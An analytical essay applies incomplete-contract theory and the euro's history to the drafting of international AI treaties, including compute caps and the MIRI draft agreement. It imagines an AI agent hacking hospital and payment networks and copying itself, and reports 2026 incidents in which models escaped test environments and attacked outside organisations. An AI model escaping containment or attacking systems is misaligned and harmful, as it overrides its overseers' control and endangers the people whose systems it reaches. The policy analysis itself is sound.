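# International AI governance that can adapt to unforeseen shocks: lessons from the euro and from incomplete-contract theory

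## Treaties, the euro and international AI governance in 2026

International AI governance is the body of treaties, institutions and informal understandings through which states try to manage artificial intelligence together. It is young and most of it is not law, but researchers have begun to draft agreements with binding obligations, including some that would stop the training of the most powerful models. Any such agreement will meet unforeseen shocks, which are events its drafters did not provide for because they did not imagine them, could not describe them or could not agree on them. Drafters therefore need to decide what to write into the text so that the parties can change a rule, suspend it, leave, or act in an emergency.

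Economists have studied a similar problem among firms. They call an agreement that does not say what each party must do in every situation an incomplete contract. The states that launched the euro in 1999 also faced this problem. They left large questions open and had to settle them during the debt crisis that began ten years later.

### How a treaty binds states

A treaty is a written agreement that is binding under international law, usually between states, though bodies such as the European Union can also join. Joining normally takes two steps. A government first signs the treaty to show that it accepts the text and intends to join. Until it decides whether to do so, it should do nothing that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state then ratifies the treaty, formally consenting to its obligations, in most countries after a vote in parliament. In the United States, ratification requires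 a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Years can pass between signing and ratifying, and some signatories never ratify. The United States signed the treaty banning all nuclear test explosions in 1996 and has still not ratified it.

Most treaties with many members enter into force only after a stated number of states have ratified them. The states that have ratified are then the treaty's parties. A treaty creates no duties for non-parties, the states that have not consented to it. Nearly every country belongs to the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but India and Pakistan never joined, so they did not breach it when they tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

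No world court has automatic power over states that break treaties. The International Court of Justice in The Hague can hear a dispute only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction, and enforcing its judgments falls to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold a veto. In practice, enforcement is left to the other parties, who may protest, impose sanctions or stop meeting their own obligations. The European Union is an exception, because its Court of Justice can rule against any member state without needing its consent each time, and can fine those that ignore its rulings.

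### The euro in outline

The euro is based on the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. Eleven states adopted the currency in 1999, notes and coins followed in 2002, and Bulgaria became the twenty-first member in January 2026. The European Central Bank sets one interest rate for all members. National governments kept control of taxes, spending and public debt, and there is no fiscal union, meaning a common budget that can move money to members in trouble. The treaties set out in detail how a country qualifies to join the euro but contain no procedure for leaving it.

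A country with its own money can let the currency fall in a slump, and its central bank can buy government debt if lenders panic. A euro member can do neither by itself. In late 2009 a new Greek government announced that the budget deficit was far larger than its predecessor had reported. Lenders demanded increasingly high interest, first from Greece and then from other members, and Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Cyprus also needed help. From 2010 governments and the European Central Bank created rescue loans, a permanent bailout fund and a promise to buy bonds, none of which the euro's founders had planned. The currency survived with all its members, although the Greek economy shrank by about a quarter.

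### International AI governance in December 2026

The only treaty devoted to AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention, opened for signature in September 2024, requires parties to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and a month later Albania became the twenty-first signatory (Council of Europe, 2026). Under the final clauses of the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty takes effect three months after it has five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The Dutch government's treaty database, in a listing that runs to June 2026, gave no date of entry into force even for the European Union, so the convention did not yet bind anyone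 in the middle of the year.

Even once in force, the treaty would do little to constrain the largest models. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), Wade Hoxtell of the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin expects its exemptions for private companies and national security to weaken it. He also argues that these compromises made the treaty easier to join and to adapt to new technology. The same trade-off will recur, because vague obligations stay applicable longer than precise ones but constrain less. China took no part in the negotiations.

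In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's forty experts summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Dialogue has sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can impose obligations on states. The international network of AI safety and security institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, cannot do so either. Nine countries and the European Union launched the network, which does not include China, in November 2024 to compare methods and run joint tests.

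The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding, but it is a regional law, not an international agreement. It applies directly in the 27 member states and to foreign companies that offer their models there. The Act sets a threshold for the computation used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations). Developers may legally train general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, but the law presumes that these models pose systemic risk, and developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer or take a model off the European market.

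The newest arrangement is between the United States and China. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 that their governments would talk about AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, the Chinese newspaper Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides established a regular dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The White House said both sides would now refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). However, the Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026),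 uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

The American and Chinese accounts of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ in substance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records Xi's call to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention a military pledge. These are political commitments, which either side can drop without breaking the law. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, but Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new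 guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026).

No international agreement, binding or otherwise, limits the development of frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time. A company could train a model a hundred times larger than any before it without violating any of the arrangements above. American export controls on advanced chips, which the Commerce Department tightened again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, come closest to a limit. But they are one country's policy towards its rivals and do not restrict American laboratories.

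### The MIRI draft

Agreements that would limit frontier AI development exist only as proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a detailed one, with a full treaty text and commentary on each article. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose researchers believe that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably lead to human extinction if built with present methods.

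The draft centers on two compute thresholds. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs are unrestricted. These thresholds are low. The ban starts at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and it would have prohibited the training of two openly available 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model, and they describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

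To enforce the thresholds, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and keep any group with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s in facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen of these data-centre chips cost about half a million dollars in 2025. The draft also prohibits research that would make AI training more efficient or undermine verification. The coalition would deny AI chips to non-parties and impose sanctions on any state that tried to build superintelligence. If sanctions failed, it would act to disrupt the state's project.

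An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members and others able to join later. A technical body under the Council would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The Council is deliberately small because an agreement is quicker to modify when few parties must approve the changes. The halt would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

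They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and propose to build up to it in stages. Many readers will also reject the premise about extinction. The draft is still useful to them because it specifies numbers and institutions, and because a treaty with a much higher cap and a more modest purpose would face the same problem as soon as the technology changed.

### The example agreement and its three shocks

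Suppose that the United States, China and forty other states ratify a much shorter treaty along the same lines. Call it the example agreement. It has five articles:

1. No party trains an AI model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or lets anyone under its jurisdiction do so.
2. Anyone who plans a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must get approval from a technical body and accept its monitoring.
3. The technical body keeps a register of large groups of AI chips and inspects them.
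4. An Executive Council, in which the United States and China each have one vote and must agree, directs the technical body.
5. Parties do not export AI chips to non-parties.

The text omits MIRI's ban on research and its provisions for disputes and enforcement. It also has no clause on changing the cap, suspending an obligation, withdrawing or acting in an emergency. A treaty this bare is a useful test case because each mechanism can be added separately to see what it changes, though it would be a poor treaty to sign.

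In shock A, better algorithms make dangerous models trainable under the cap. The cap limits the number of operations used in training, but the danger depends on what the finished model can do, and better algorithms produce more capable models from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability have fallen threefold each year. If that continues, a run of 10^24 FLOP *t* years into the agreement will match a run of 3^*t* × 10^24 FLOP on its first day. After two years, the cap will allow models that would once have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice the figure for DeepSeek-R1. After a little over four years, the factor will reach 100. A model that once needed the full 10^24 FLOP will then need only 10^22, so it will also fall outside monitoring under article 2.

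Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues quote. That equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate. If a laboratory published a method of that kind, a developer could then train a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, while staying well within the cap and without breaking the agreement. This would be an unforeseen shock even though the drafters knew that algorithms improve, because they could not tell how fast and wrote no rule for it.

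In shock B, a non-party gains the means to train at the cap, which takes only modest hardware. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 useful operations per second in training, so 10^24 FLOP takes about a billion chip-seconds, or twelve days on a thousand chips and about two years on sixteen. At 2025 prices the thousand chips cost about 31 million dollars, which almost any government could afford. Article 5 stands in the way, but a state outside the agreement can get round it by smuggling chips or learning to make them. Articles 1 and 2 do not apply to that state, so it can train far above the cap if it finds more chips. Every party then has reason to reconsider its own restraint, especially the outsider's military rivals. Scher and colleagues regard this as a central weakness of any narrow pact. They estimate that a halt by the United States and China alone, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably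 last a couple of years before the next country caught up.

In shock C, an AI system causes harm across borders within hours. A company in one party state runs an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself, which it trained lawfully with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. One night the agent starts breaking into hospital and payment networks in six countries and copying itself onto the machines it reaches. By morning, hospitals are cancelling operations. Again no party has violated any article, because the agreement regulates training and the harm comes from use. The Executive Council could meet, but article 4 gives it authority only over the technical body. The state where the company has its servers can order a shutdown under its own law, but if it hesitates or does not believe the other states, nobody has the right under the agreement to insist on one.

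## Incomplete contracts: why treaties have gaps and who decides in them

Economists measure gaps like the one in shock C against an ideal, the complete contract, which assigns an action to every situation that could arise. *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) represents it as a function *f* that gives the parties an action *f*(θ) for each possible state of the world θ. An incomplete contract gives no action for some states, or prescribes the same action in states that call for different ones. The example agreement has the first problem in shock C and the second in shock A.

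No treaty comes close to covering every possible event, partly because some events never occur to the drafters. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea divides up the minerals of the deep seabed in detail but has no rule on who owns the genes of the organisms living there, because hardly anyone at the negotiations expected them to be worth money. States did not agree on a treaty covering those genes until 2023.

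Other events are easy to imagine but hard to define in terms that an inspector or a judge could apply. The 1968 nuclear treaty forbids most of its members from making nuclear weapons but allows them nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for either use, and inspectors can weigh the uranium but cannot measure a government's purpose. The parties to the example agreement likewise care about dangerous models, but nobody has a test of danger that all 42 would accept, so they capped FLOP, which an inspector can at least estimate.

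A gap can also be deliberate. The drafters of the 1949 North Atlantic Treaty foresaw an armed attack on a member, but they left each ally free to respond with "such action as it deems necessary" because the United States Senate would not accept an automatic duty to go to war.

The remedy for a gap in a treaty depends on its cause. If the gap exists because something is hard to measure, a better test may close it. The parties cannot write rules for events that nobody imagined, so they can only agree in advance on who will decide. Gaps left on purpose are the most awkward, because whoever has to decide also inherits the disagreement that caused the gap. A government that feared losing the argument during the drafting has little reason to let someone else settle it later.

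### Residual control rights and hold-up

When an agreement does not cover a situation, somebody still decides what happens. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, built a theory of the firm on this observation. They divide the rights over an asset into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual control rights, which cover everything else. They define owning an asset as holding its residual control rights. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, the book sells well, and the publisher wants a second print run that the contract does not mention. Whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it.

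Ownership then affects how much each side invests in the relationship. In their model, two managers sign a contract at date 0. Each then makes an investment that is too complex to specify in the contract, such as the effort of building a well-run supplier. At date 1 the uncertainty is resolved, and someone must choose how to use each firm's assets. The managers could not have described those choices at date 0, but they can now negotiate over them. Negotiation costs nothing and both know the facts, so they always reach the most valuable outcome. The terms depend on what each could do if the talks failed, which depends on who owns which assets.

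Suppose that the two managers split the gain from reaching a deal equally. Write *B* for a manager's benefit with a deal and *B*⁰ for the benefit without one. Manager 1 receives the no-deal benefit plus half of the total gain:

*B*₁⁰ + ½[(*B*₁ + *B*₂) − (*B*₁⁰ + *B*₂⁰)] = ½(*B*₁ + *B*₁⁰) + ½(*B*₂ − *B*₂⁰)

Only the first term on the right depends on manager 1's own investment. An investment that raises *B*₁ by 10 and does not change *B*₁⁰ therefore earns manager 1 only 5. If it cost 7, manager 1 would not make it, although the two firms together would have gained 3. Economists call this hold-up. Giving manager 1 ownership of the other firm's assets raises *B*₁⁰, which strengthens manager 1's incentive to invest but weakens manager 2's, so it is best for the manager whose investment matters most to own the assets.

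*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore 1990) reduces residual control to the power to exclude others from an asset. In its main example, a chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that will be worth 240 to a tycoon, but only aboard a particular yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon. An even three-way split gives the chef 80, less than the training cost, so the chef does not train. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef does not need this particular skipper, since others are available. The chef then splits the 240 with the tycoon alone, gets 120 and does train. Suppose the skipper can also spend 100 on something worth another 240. Both the chef and the skipper will then invest only if the tycoon owns the yacht, so control should sometimes go to a party that the others cannot do without, even if that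 party invests nothing.

The yacht story does not depend on surprise. In an earlier paper, *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), Hart and Moore studied a buyer and a seller who know from the start which good they will trade but cannot prove to a court how much it turned out to be worth or to cost. That alone leads them to revise the contract later, and the prospect of revision discourages investment.

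The same arithmetic applies to the example agreement. Suppose a state other than the United States and China can spend 100 on fitting its chip factories with tracking equipment. The equipment will be worth 240 if, after some shock, the Executive Council adopts a rule that relies on it. Both Council members must consent, so the state will have to share the benefit with two governments, perhaps by making concessions on other matters. It can expect a third of the benefit, or 80, so it does not invest. If one body could adopt the rule by itself, the state could expect 120 and would invest. Each additional veto makes preparing for a shock less attractive.

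### Whether indescribable events matter

Maskin and Tirole doubted that the theory had a sound foundation. Economists had attributed gaps in contracts to transaction costs, meaning the difficulty of foreseeing events, writing them all down and having a court enforce the result. But their models also assumed that the parties can calculate the average return on their investments, which requires a probability for every possible payoff. Maskin and Tirole argued that parties who can do this do not need to describe the events in advance, because they can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know them.

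In shock A, the parties cannot describe in advance the method that will one day make small training runs dangerous. They could still agree at the outset to respond to whatever method appears with the countermeasure that gives each of them a stated level of benefit. When the method appears, one party proposes a countermeasure, and the rules of the procedure make an honest proposal its best choice. Maskin and Tirole prove that, under certain conditions, such a contract does as well as one that describes every event in advance. The main condition is that the parties can commit not to renegotiate. If they cannot, the result still holds provided that they are at least slightly averse to risk.

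Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to give incompleteness a rigorous basis. Maskin and Tirole themselves count it among the special settings in which the best possible contract is no contract at all. The dispute was more about foundations than conclusions. In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (2002), Maskin called the literature's insights into ownership valuable and said he did not dispute them. Hart eventually conceded the point about foundations, according to the economist Luigi Zingales, quoted in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *An Intellectual Contract Honored*.

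Maskin and Tirole's objection is weaker for states than for firms, mainly because their procedure needs someone to carry out its result even when one party dislikes it. Two companies can turn to a court for that, but the United States and China have no such court. The objection also assumes that the parties share the same beliefs about the future and that both learn the true state of the world afterwards, whereas governments disagree widely about the dangers of AI and keep military projects secret. This difference may matter less, because Maskin and Tirole conjecture that their theorem would survive differing beliefs and private information. The objection is still useful to drafters because it shows that parties can agree on a procedure and on how to share the burden without knowing what the shock will be.

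*Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) drops the assumption, made in Hart's earlier work, that renegotiation always ends well. It distinguishes performance within the letter of a contract, which a court can enforce, from performance within its spirit, which no court can. People willingly perform within the spirit when they get what they feel entitled to, and hold some of that performance back when they don't, which Hart and Moore call shading. For example, a caterer who feels cheated still delivers the wedding cake, but makes it with cheaper ingredients.

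Each side feels entitled to the best outcome the contract permits. Suppose a good is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller nothing. If the contract fixes the price at 50, neither side could have hoped for a better price, and the whole gain of 100 survives. If the contract allows any price from 0 to 100 and they settle on 50, each is aggrieved by 50, because the buyer had hoped to pay 0 and the seller to receive 100. In the model, each inflicts a loss on the other equal to a fraction θ of its own grievance, so the total gain falls to 100 − 100θ. If θ is one half, flexibility destroys half the value. But a fixed price can prevent a worthwhile trade. If the seller's costs unexpectedly rise to 60, the seller will refuse to trade at 50, and a gain of 40 is lost.

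Laboratory evidence fits the model. Hart, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, an experimental sequel with the same main title, found substantial shading under flexible contracts and much less under rigid ones. They also found that competition before signing made people accept the terms as fair. This limits how far the result applies to treaties, because a buyer can choose among many caterers but the United States cannot replace China with another treaty partner. Governments may therefore resent the terms of a rigid treaty too.

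States can also shade. A party to the example agreement that lost a vote on the cap could comply with every article but admit inspectors at the last legal moment and volunteer no information. The technical body would then have a register of chips but know very little else about what that party was doing.

### Rigid rules, discretion and courts in trade agreements

Trade economists have applied this theory to treaties more extensively than anyone else. The World Trade Organization (WTO) and its predecessor, the GATT of 1947, limit tariffs but for a long time left governments nearly free to subsidise their own industries. A government may always charge less than the tariff limit, and apart from some escape clauses, the limits do not vary with economic conditions. Henrik Horn, Giovanni Maggi and Robert Staiger showed in a 2010 paper that a single assumption can explain these features: an agreement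 is harder to negotiate the more policies it covers and the more situations it distinguishes.

*Trade Agreements as Incomplete Contracts* (Maggi 2011) summarises the finding that it is never worthwhile to bind subsidies while leaving tariffs free. Leaving subsidies to national discretion makes sense if the countries have little power over world prices, if they trade little, or if subsidies are a poor substitute for tariffs as a way to gain at a partner's expense. Discretion does more harm as trade grows, which may explain why the WTO began to regulate subsidies when the GATT had not.

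The condition about substitutes applies to compute caps. The example agreement limits training runs and leaves research on better algorithms to each state. By the reasoning of Horn, Maggi and Staiger, this is a sensible way to simplify the agreement if research is a poor substitute for computing power. But shock A shows that research is a very good substitute in AI, because a state that hits the cap can put its money into algorithms. Under the model, the agreement should therefore restrict research too, as the MIRI draft does. However, rules on research are much harder to verify than rules on chips, which makes them harder to write and enforce.

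Even a well-drafted trade agreement leaves cases open, and most WTO disputes concern vague or missing provisions. In a 2011 paper, Maggi and Staiger asked how much freedom judges should have in such cases. The answer depends on how accurate the judges' information about the facts is. If it is accurate, the parties should leave gaps and let the judges fill them. If it is moderately accurate, the parties should write vague obligations and let the judges interpret them. If it is poor, they should write a rigid or vague text and bar the judges from completing it. In the model, it is never best to let a court set aside an obligation that the text states clearly.

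Much of a court's value comes from preventing disputes, because a government that expects an accurate ruling behaves well without one. Inaccurate courts lead to more disputes. In trade, importing countries raise unjustified barriers hoping to get away with it, and exporting countries complain about justified ones. An AI tribunal would probably be inaccurate at first, because judging whether a model is dangerous is harder than judging whether a tariff exceeds its ceiling, and the companies hold most of the evidence. This suggests that the parties should give a new tribunal clear rules and little discretion at first, and extend its mandate as testing methods improve.

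### The choice in numbers

The best choice depends on the risk of a shock, as an invented example shows. Suppose the 42 parties are considering three ways to limit training, and a shock occurs with probability *p*. A rigid cap allows firm plans and is worth 10 in normal times, but the parties lose 30 if a shock makes it wrong. A cap that a joint body can change is worth only 8 in normal times, because governments lobby the body and prepare less for a future it might alter, but the parties lose only 5 in a shock. Leaving the matter to each state is worth 4 in both cases.

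| Arrangement | Normal times | Under the shock | Expected value | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid rule | 10 | −30 | 10 − 40*p* | *p* is below 2/27 (about 7%) |
| Joint body may change the rule | 8 | −5 | 8 − 13*p* | *p* is between 2/27 and 4/13 |
| National discretion | 4 | 4 | 4 | *p* is above 4/13 (about 31%) |

Weighting each payoff by its probability gives the rigid rule an expected value of 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p*, or 10 − 40*p*. The rigid rule and the joint body are equally good when 10 − 40*p* = 8 − 13*p*, at a probability of about 7%. The joint body and discretion are equally good when 8 − 13*p* = 4, at about 31%. Without a joint body, the parties would switch from the rigid rule to discretion at 15%. The joint body helps most at that probability, where it is worth about 6 and the other two are worth 4.

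So far the joint body has always managed to act, but the Executive Council in the example agreement may not, because either of its two members can block a decision. Let *d* be the chance of deadlock under a shock, in which case the old cap stays in force and the parties lose 30 instead of 5. The expected value of the joint body falls to 8 − 13*p* − 25*pd*. With a 50% chance of deadlock, the body is the best choice only if the probability of the shock is between about 14% and 16%. If the chance of deadlock is above about 55%, the body is never the best choice, because it helps too little in a crisis to make up for what the parties give up in normal times.

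The case for discretion depends heavily on the assumption that it yields 4 under the shock. In shock B, states without a common rule might well race one another. If discretion then yielded −10, its expected value would be 4 − 14*p*, which is lower than the joint body's at every probability. Opponents of a binding AI agreement often argue that the technology is too uncertain to regulate. That argument holds only if uncertainty hurts a fixed rule more than it hurts the absence of one. The argument looks stronger for slow-moving harms that each country can handle at home than for military competition.

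### Agreements that no court can enforce

The models of firms all assume a court that will protect the yacht's owner, even though it will not judge the quality of the chef's cooking. States have no such court, and the protection can fail even where they have set one up. The WTO's appeals court lost its quorum in December 2019, after the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that lost a case could then stall the ruling by appealing to a court that could not hear the appeal.

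International law has a default rule for gaps in treaties. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, between France and Turkey, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that one may not presume restrictions on the independence of states. National governments therefore keep the residual control right, the right to decide whatever a treaty leaves open, unless they expressly hand it over. Drafters who leave a gap have in effect chosen national discretion.

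Alexander Cooley and Hendrik Spruyt's *Contracting States* (2009) applies incomplete-contract theory to agreements in which states share or transfer parts of their sovereignty, with cases including decolonisation, American military bases abroad and European integration. It distinguishes control rights over a territory from the right to use it, and argues that states often leave terms open on purpose and expect to bargain again. In the Philippines, for example, the United States had the right to use the land for its bases, while the Philippines kept the land and the residual right. A 1947 agreement gave the United States use of the bases for 99 years, but in 1966 the two governments shortened the term to end in 1991. That year the Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty by one vote. The Americans left in 1992, after spending decades and large sums building up the naval station at Subic Bay.

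This is why possession matters more among states than among firms. Hart and Moore's narrow 1990 definition of control as the power to exclude fits AI chips rather well. A treaty may place a data centre under international monitoring, but the government on whose soil it stands can still lock out the inspectors. The host state has the same power over the servers in shock C. To move that control, the parties would need more than treaty rights. They would need a physical measure, such as keeping chips in a third country or building in a switch that requires several governments to keep it on.

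Renegotiation also works less well between governments. In Grossman and Hart's model, managers always reach the best outcome because one can pay the other to agree. Maggi points out that governments have no efficient way to compensate each other. In the WTO, a government usually collects its compensation by raising its own tariffs, which makes both countries poorer. A party that would gain 50 from changing the AI cap may therefore fail to persuade a party that would lose 20, although a payment would leave both better off. Either party can also leave if the agreement no longer serves it. Without a court, a rule lasts only as long as each important party prefers it to what would follow its collapse.

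### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

Officials in Brussels now face a gap of this kind. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. On 2 August the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to The Next Web, it then had 36 people, which is few to judge the internal tests of two of the largest laboratories.

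Loss of control seems to fall squarely within the AI Act. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission named it among the dangers that developers of the most advanced models must address. But Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market or goes into service. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue this puts the two incidents beyond the Commission's reach.

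There are also arguments that the Act applies before release. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use, and that duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though the drafters had planned trials in mind rather than an agent's escape. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), written from the scientists' perspective, argues that the law covers more research than many of them suppose.

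The drafters foresaw testing and exempted it to protect innovation, presumably assuming that a model under test stays in the laboratory. The exemption therefore applies to the summer's events, though it was written for different circumstances, much as the example agreement's cap still applies after better algorithms have made it useless. Whether this counts as a gap or a clear answer affects who decides. Judges can interpret the wording if they find it open, but if they find it clear, under Maggi and Staiger's model they should leave it alone, and only the EU's legislators could change it.

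The Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings. According to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin, OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. In October the Office sent formal requests for information, and on 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on incidents in which developers lost control of models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that investigations could begin that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

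An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August, already governs how the Commission opens a case and how a company may respond to its preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales, and a company that objects can go to the Court of Justice, which would have to decide how far the exemption extends. Under the example agreement, the same dispute would go to the Executive Council, and the United States could veto any decision against the two companies, both of which are American.

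## The missing fiscal union: launching an agreement without a part it was known to need

The drafters of the EU's research exemption probably did not foresee a model escaping from a test, but the founders of the euro knew what they were leaving out. Economists had argued since the 1960s that countries sharing a currency need a way to cushion an asymmetric shock, which hits one of them much harder than the others. Official experts had estimated how large a common budget this would take, but governments could not agree to one and launched the currency without it.

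### What a country gives up with its exchange rate

In *A Theory of Optimum Currency Areas* (1961), Mundell imagined two regions, A and B, both with full employment. Buyers then switch from B's goods to A's. Wages and prices in B do not fall quickly, so B gets unemployment while A gets inflation. If each region has its own floating currency, B's loses value, its goods become cheaper abroad, and both problems ease. With a shared currency, the central bank has to choose which problem to ease. If it expands the money supply to reduce unemployment in B, prices in A rise further.

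When a country devalues its currency by 20%, its hotels and everything else priced in that currency immediately become cheaper for foreigners. A country without its own currency has to lower its prices by cutting wages, one contract at a time, while its households still owe the same amount on their mortgages.

Mundell thought a shared currency would work well where workers readily move between regions, and he left open whether Western Europe was such a place. Even in the United States, migration responds weakly to income. *Fiscal Federalism and Optimum Currency Areas* (Sala-i-Martin and Sachs, 1991) reports an estimate that when a state's income per person is 1% higher, migration raises its population growth by only 0.026 percentage points a year. Moving within Europe is harder because it often means learning a new language.

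Peter Kenen added a shared budget to the theory of optimum currency areas in a 1969 essay, which *An Optimum Currency Area Odyssey* (Dellas and Tavlas, 2010) counts among the theory's three founding papers. The main benefit of a fiscal union is that when one government taxes and pays benefits across the whole currency area, money flows to a region in trouble without anyone having to vote on it.

*The MacDougall Report* (Biehl, Brown and colleagues, 1977), written for the European Commission by a group of economists under Sir Donald MacDougall, studied eight countries. It found that when a region's outside sales fell, lower tax bills and higher benefits could automatically make up one-half to two-thirds of the short-term loss of income. The European Community's institutions spent only 0.7% of the area's output, too little to support its members in this way, and the group called this an important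 reason why monetary union was impracticable at the time. It thought a budget of 5 to 7% of output could support a monetary union, with welfare left almost entirely to national governments, though some of the economists were more confident of this than others. The EU budget today is about 1% of output.

A committee chaired by Jacques Delors, the Commission's president, drew up the plan for the euro. Its members included all twelve of the Community's central-bank governors (Enderlein and Rubio, *25 Years After the Delors Report*, 2014). The committee's *Report on economic and monetary union in the European Community* (Committee for the Study of Economic and Monetary Union, 1989) warned that members would lose the exchange rate as a remedy, and that the Community's budget would probably remain very small, with much of it unavailable for fighting slumps. The committee mostly took the small budget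 as given, though later writers sometimes describe the report as a call for a common shock absorber. It proposed that governments coordinate their national budgets and accept binding limits on their deficits. It also allowed for temporary official financing in some cases, on terms that would push the recipient to adjust faster.

### What Maastricht put in its place

The Maastricht Treaty contained three safeguards. Governments were to keep their yearly deficits below 3% of output and their debts below 60%, and ministers could fine a euro member that persistently broke the deficit limit. Central banks could not lend to governments or buy bonds directly from them. They could buy government bonds from investors, however, and the European Central Bank's later rescue depended on that distinction. Under the no-bail-out rule, neither the Community nor any member would take on another member's debts.

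These rules were meant to stop governments from borrowing too much. Kenen (2000), in *Currency Areas, Policy Domains, and the Institutionalization of Fixed Exchange Rates*, explains why a shared currency might tempt them to. A government that borrows heavily raises the risk of inflation for the whole union, and the other members pay part of the cost through higher interest rates. None of the three rules helps a careful government that has bad luck.

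The drafters also left a way around the no-bail-out rule. In *Why can't Europe save itself?*, Cohen (2015) points to another article that allowed financial assistance to a member "seriously threatened with severe difficulties", and calls the ban a dead letter.

The deficit limit faced its first serious test in November 2003. France and Germany had both exceeded 3%, and the Commission recommended moving them one step closer to fines. The finance ministers, who had the final say, did not reach the required majority and put the procedure on hold. The Court of Justice annulled that decision in July 2004 because the ministers had departed from the treaty's procedure, but it could not make them vote for penalties. The ministers loosened the rules in 2005. Cohen cites evidence that the limits restrained some smaller members, but when ministers finally took up fines for Spain and Portugal in 2016,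 they set them at zero.

The governments acting as judges in this system expected to need leniency themselves one day. The Executive Council of the example agreement would be in a worse position because it consists of the two states most likely to want to train above the cap, and each could veto a finding against itself.

### One shock in numbers

Suppose a region with a yearly income of 100 billion loses 10 billion because its main industry collapses, while the rest of the union is unharmed. In the United States, the federal budget makes up part of such a loss. Sala-i-Martin and Sachs compared nine American regions and found that when a region's income falls by a dollar, its people pay about 34 cents less in federal tax and receive about 6 cents more in federal transfers. At those rates, the federal budget would offset about 4 billion of the region's loss, leaving about 6 billion.

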